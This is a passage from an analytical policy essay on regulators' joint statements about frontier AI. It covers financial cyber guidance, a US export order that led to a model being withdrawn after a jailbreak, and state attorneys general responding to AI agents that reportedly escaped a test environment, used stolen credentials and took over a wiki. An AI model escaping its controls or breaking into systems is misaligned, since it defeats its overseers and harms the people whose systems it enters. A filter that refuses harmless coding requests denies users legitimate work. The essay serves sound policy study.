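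AI differs from banking most in whether rivals are outside the regulators' reach. Many nonbank lenders were legally outside the agencies' remits, but UK consumer and data protection law can apply to almost any company that offers an AI product to people in the UK, even if no regulator supervises it. A developer abroad may still be out of reach in practice, and people can download some models and run them without the developer's help. A statement that made well-known agents more cautious might therefore push some users towards agents that ask fewer questions.

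Developers could also help other companies offer what they had stopped offering themselves, much as banks lent to the nonbanks that took over their borrowers. Suppose that, after a joint statement, a developer stops its own assistant from buying financial products without approval but still sells access to the underlying model. A small company could then use that model to build an agent that buys insurance without asking. Researchers who tested only the developer's assistant would conclude that the statement had worked. They would also have to test the agents that other companies had built on the model to find out whether customers were any better protected.

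## Joint statements about frontier AI models

Regulators have issued joint statements about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but they wrote the two main ones for banks and insurers rather than for the companies that build the models. Fear of cyberattacks prompted both. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and financial regulators worried that criminals would soon use such models to find weaknesses in banks' software faster than the banks could fix them.

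### Two statements to financial firms

The Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI models on 15 May 2026. In the text, which the FCA hosts, they wrote that current models can already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. Berchem, in *A joint regulator warning*, linked the statement to newly released models such as Mythos.

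They asked for action in five areas. Boards should understand the risk well enough to decide how much to spend, including on old systems their makers no longer support. Firms should find and fix weaknesses faster and in larger numbers, and keep track of outside software, including open-source code. They should also limit what an intruder could reach and be able to recover quickly.

The signatories explain in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, but Baker McKenzie told clients in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) that the statement was a clear signal of how the FCA would apply existing rules. The only follow-up the signatories promised was to monitor developments and talk to firms through an industry group on resilience. They did not promise inspections, exercises or data requests, though supervisors can use all three without announcing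 them first.

The three EU financial supervisors, for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA), followed on 31 July. By then they had more to respond to. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had issued a formal warning about frontier models on 25 June. The European Commission had published an action plan on AI and cyber security on 7 July. The European Central Bank had written to the chief executives of the largest banks, telling them to deal promptly with weaknesses its inspectors had already found.

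The resulting text, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), groups its advice under prevention, detection and management. An annex gives examples, such as automating urgent repairs on backup systems as well as main ones, scanning continuously instead of once a year, and rehearsing the failure of several systems at once. The supervisors wrote that the annex adds no requirements and that a small firm need not do as much as a large one.

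Their follow-up is more definite than the British one. ESMA (2026) encouraged firms and national supervisors to use the statement as a basis for their regular discussions. The EU supervisors also expect to cover AI-enabled attacks when they examine critical technology suppliers in 2027 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on financial firms' computer systems. *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026) reported that they have designated 19 such suppliers. The first list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Examining how Google's cloud serves European banks does not include checking how Google tests its AI models.

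Neither statement binds the developers. The EU supervisors noted that the AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable models, but the Commission enforces those duties. According to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models*, the supervisors repeated the Systemic Risk Board's call for AI providers to be involved when they backed its warning. A developer could ignore that call without breaking any rule.

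The signatories made this choice because their remit is to examine banks and insurers. That kind of supervision seems to have made the US lending guidance effective. Their statements may well lead banks to repair software sooner, but banks cannot control what Mythos will do for an attacker. Banks that do repair software sooner may be reacting to the same news as the regulators rather than to the statements.

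### When one department acted alone

Four weeks after the British statement, an order from a single US government department led Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model. Anthropic released two versions of the model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both versions for everyone.

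Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

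No joint statement on AI has changed a product nearly as quickly. One reason is that nobody else had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter went through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences, but not letters of this kind, which privately tell one company that it now needs a licence.

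The order also affected companies that it did not name. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers could show new models to the government before release. That executive order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that the broad launch waited for approval in July. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. In terms of the deterrence model, one sanction seems to have raised every developer's estimate of *p*.

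It is much less clear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic reported that all eight of the other models it tested, including some from competitors, could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

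That secrecy is the first of two common objections. The public could read the order only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argued that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public unsure what threat the government is addressing. The voluntary framework has the same problem. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August without publishing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that this left basic questions open, such as which models it covers. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could use a secret process to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Kessler responded to calls for more rules by saying that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

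The second objection is legal. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether chatting with a model counts as a release, because the user receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also cited a provision on military intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted every foreign national.

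Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay answers that export rules already exempt a similar case. Showing a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though skilled programmers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. This argument would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreign users. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and the courts may never rule on the question.

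### What the attorneys general asked Congress for

An export order controls who can use a model, but the worst incident of the summer came from AI agents that a developer was still testing. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken in with stolen credentials, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

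Twenty-six attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, responded with a joint letter to the leaders of Congress, published on 24 September. They asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of incidents with published findings, and safety decisions by people who are not under pressure to maximise profit. They also wanted international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone and to let state officials enforce the new federal law.

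The attorneys general argued that AI companies may be able to prevent such harm, but that their "incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed" (letter quoted in Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). They also accused OpenAI of not disclosing that its agents had taken over a German wiki until journalists reported it.

The financial supervisors had called existing EU law a "solid foundation", but the attorneys general were in effect admitting that their own powers fall short, although they regularly use them against AI companies. Consumer protection law deals mainly with how a company treats its customers, rather than with what happens inside a laboratory's test environment. The attorneys general wrote that the AI agents' actions would probably have been crimes if a person had committed them, but it is hard to prosecute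 anyone for a break-in that nobody ordered.

Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, preferred to try the powers they already had. In early August they told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt some high-risk cyber security tests. Oklahoma's attorney general was the only one to sign both this letter and the one to Congress, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI halted the tests, but the letter to Congress contained no request to any company.

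The September letter had fewer signatures than one from November 2025, in which 36 attorneys general asked Congress not to block state AI laws (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). The difference makes sense, since the earlier letter only defended powers that all the signatories already had. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the kind of law the September letter requested.

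### Who has direct powers over developers

The main bodies with powers written specifically for frontier developers are the European Commission's AI Office, the state of California, New York from 1 January 2027, and the Commerce Department, whose authority is in dispute.

| Authority and law | Main duties on developers | Maximum fine | Power to order a model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
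| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | No |

JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) counted the California law among those that filled gaps left by Congress. The law requires large developers to explain how they would limit catastrophic risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). A company that publishes such a plan and then ignores it has broken the law, so enforcers can check its conduct against the plan.

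For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or 300 times the Californian maximum of $1 million for one violation. If the developer put its chance of a Californian fine at 5%, its expected penalty would be only $50,000. The state laws therefore depend mostly on publicity and on companies wanting to be seen to obey.

It is unclear whether the Commission, California and New York have formally agreed to share incident reports or divide up cases. The two states' attorneys general both signed the September letter, but that was a joint request to Congress and does not settle who investigates what. Suppose an agent escaped from a test environment on 1 March 2027 and its developer noticed the same day. The developer would have to tell New York by 4 March but could wait until 16 March to tell California. Unless New York shared what it knew, Californian officials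 might not learn of the escape for another 12 days.

A joint statement would be useful here because the authorities could agree to accept a single form for reports, which would lower the cost of complying, and say which of them will lead on each kind of incident. New York could also connect the two groups of regulators, because its legislators put the office that administers the RAISE Act inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

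### A bridge to new laws or a reason to postpone them?

The first argument for joint statements on frontier AI is speed, as it was in Wu's defence of informal warnings. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. By contrast, the UK financial authorities published their statement within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

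Supporters can add that the two financial texts rest on binding resilience rules, which supervisors can already enforce. Statements also avoid the legal trouble that Commerce ran into. Another Just Security article argued that the administration could not lawfully have set up compulsory licensing without an existing or new statute. Until Congress acts, a voluntary text may be the most that some US agencies can safely produce. Joint texts can also help bring about a law, which was the purpose of the attorneys general's letter.

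Critics think such statements reassure people about the wrong thing. After the May statement, a minister could say that the authorities had acted on frontier AI, although nothing had changed for the companies that build it. The work fell on the possible victims of an attack. A large bank can hire more security staff, but a small one depends on its software suppliers.

Critics also doubt that voluntary arrangements work with developers. After the escapes of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting with powers to investigate. On this view, each new statement that existing law is a solid foundation makes it easier for legislators to delay adding to it. A temporary fix can also become permanent, as the FDA's informal policy on medical software did. Axios' *AI+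 Government* described the White House's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that never spells out the rules.

Nobody has shown that a legislature postponed a law because regulators issued a joint statement, and it would be difficult to prove. The EU supervisors' statement can't have delayed the Commission's power to fine developers, which began two days later. Delay is a more serious worry in the UK, where the Treasury, which can propose legislation, signed the May statement when Britain had no comparable law on frontier developers.

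Whether a joint statement acts as a bridge to legislation or a substitute for it depends largely on whether the firms it addresses already have a legal duty. Banks do, so a statement explaining that duty does not take the place of legislation, and the argument that it acts as a bridge is stronger. A statement addressed to developers in a country without a law on frontier AI would be more likely to act as a substitute for one. Regulators could reduce that risk by listing the powers they lack and setting a date to report whether the voluntary approach has worked.

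### A statement whose effect could be measured

To report on that date, they would need to write the statement so that its effect could be measured. If the Commission, California and New York wrote that "Developers should respond promptly to serious jailbreaks", for example, no one could test whether that sentence had any effect.

The regulators would first have to define a serious jailbreak. Anthropic, which is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Government testers should do the scoring, because developers have an interest in rating jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

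They would also need to define a repair. They might count a jailbreak as repaired if it works in fewer than one attempt in 100, and ask for the repair within 14 days. A developer could meet that target by making the model refuse almost every question about software, so the testers should also record how many harmless requests it refuses.

Then they would need a comparison. The statement could name 12 developers and draw lots to decide which six have to meet the target from January and which six from a year later. Suppose that the share of serious jailbreaks repaired within 14 days rises from 40% to 70% in the first group, and from 35% to 50% in the second, which has no deadline yet. The estimated effect is

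(70 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 15 percentage points

If the testers send each developer ten jailbreaks in the quarter before the deadline and ten in the quarter after, each percentage is based on 60 jailbreaks. The standard error of the estimate is then

√((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 60) ≈ 12.4 percentage points

Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 points. With four quarters of tests on each side, each percentage would rest on 240 jailbreaks and the standard error would fall to about 6.2 points, so a gap of 15 would probably be real. (The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, since jailbreaks sent to the same developer are not independent.)

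The testing would therefore have to start a year before the first deadline, and joint statements would lose much of the speed that makes them attractive. The testers could finish in one quarter by sending each developer 40 jailbreaks instead of ten, but they would have to find 480 serious ones in that time. A compromise would be to start testing now, before anyone has drafted a statement, and publish quarterly results that name the developers.

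Drawing lots also has a drawback, because six developers could leave serious jailbreaks open for an extra year. But it makes the usual assumption of difference-in-differences much safer, because neither the regulators nor the developers choose the groups. Developers in the second group might start early to avoid an embarrassing first result, which would make the estimate too low.

The method would fail for models that people can download. A developer can release a repaired version, but anyone who kept the old one can still use the jailbreak, so the testers would have to report such models separately.
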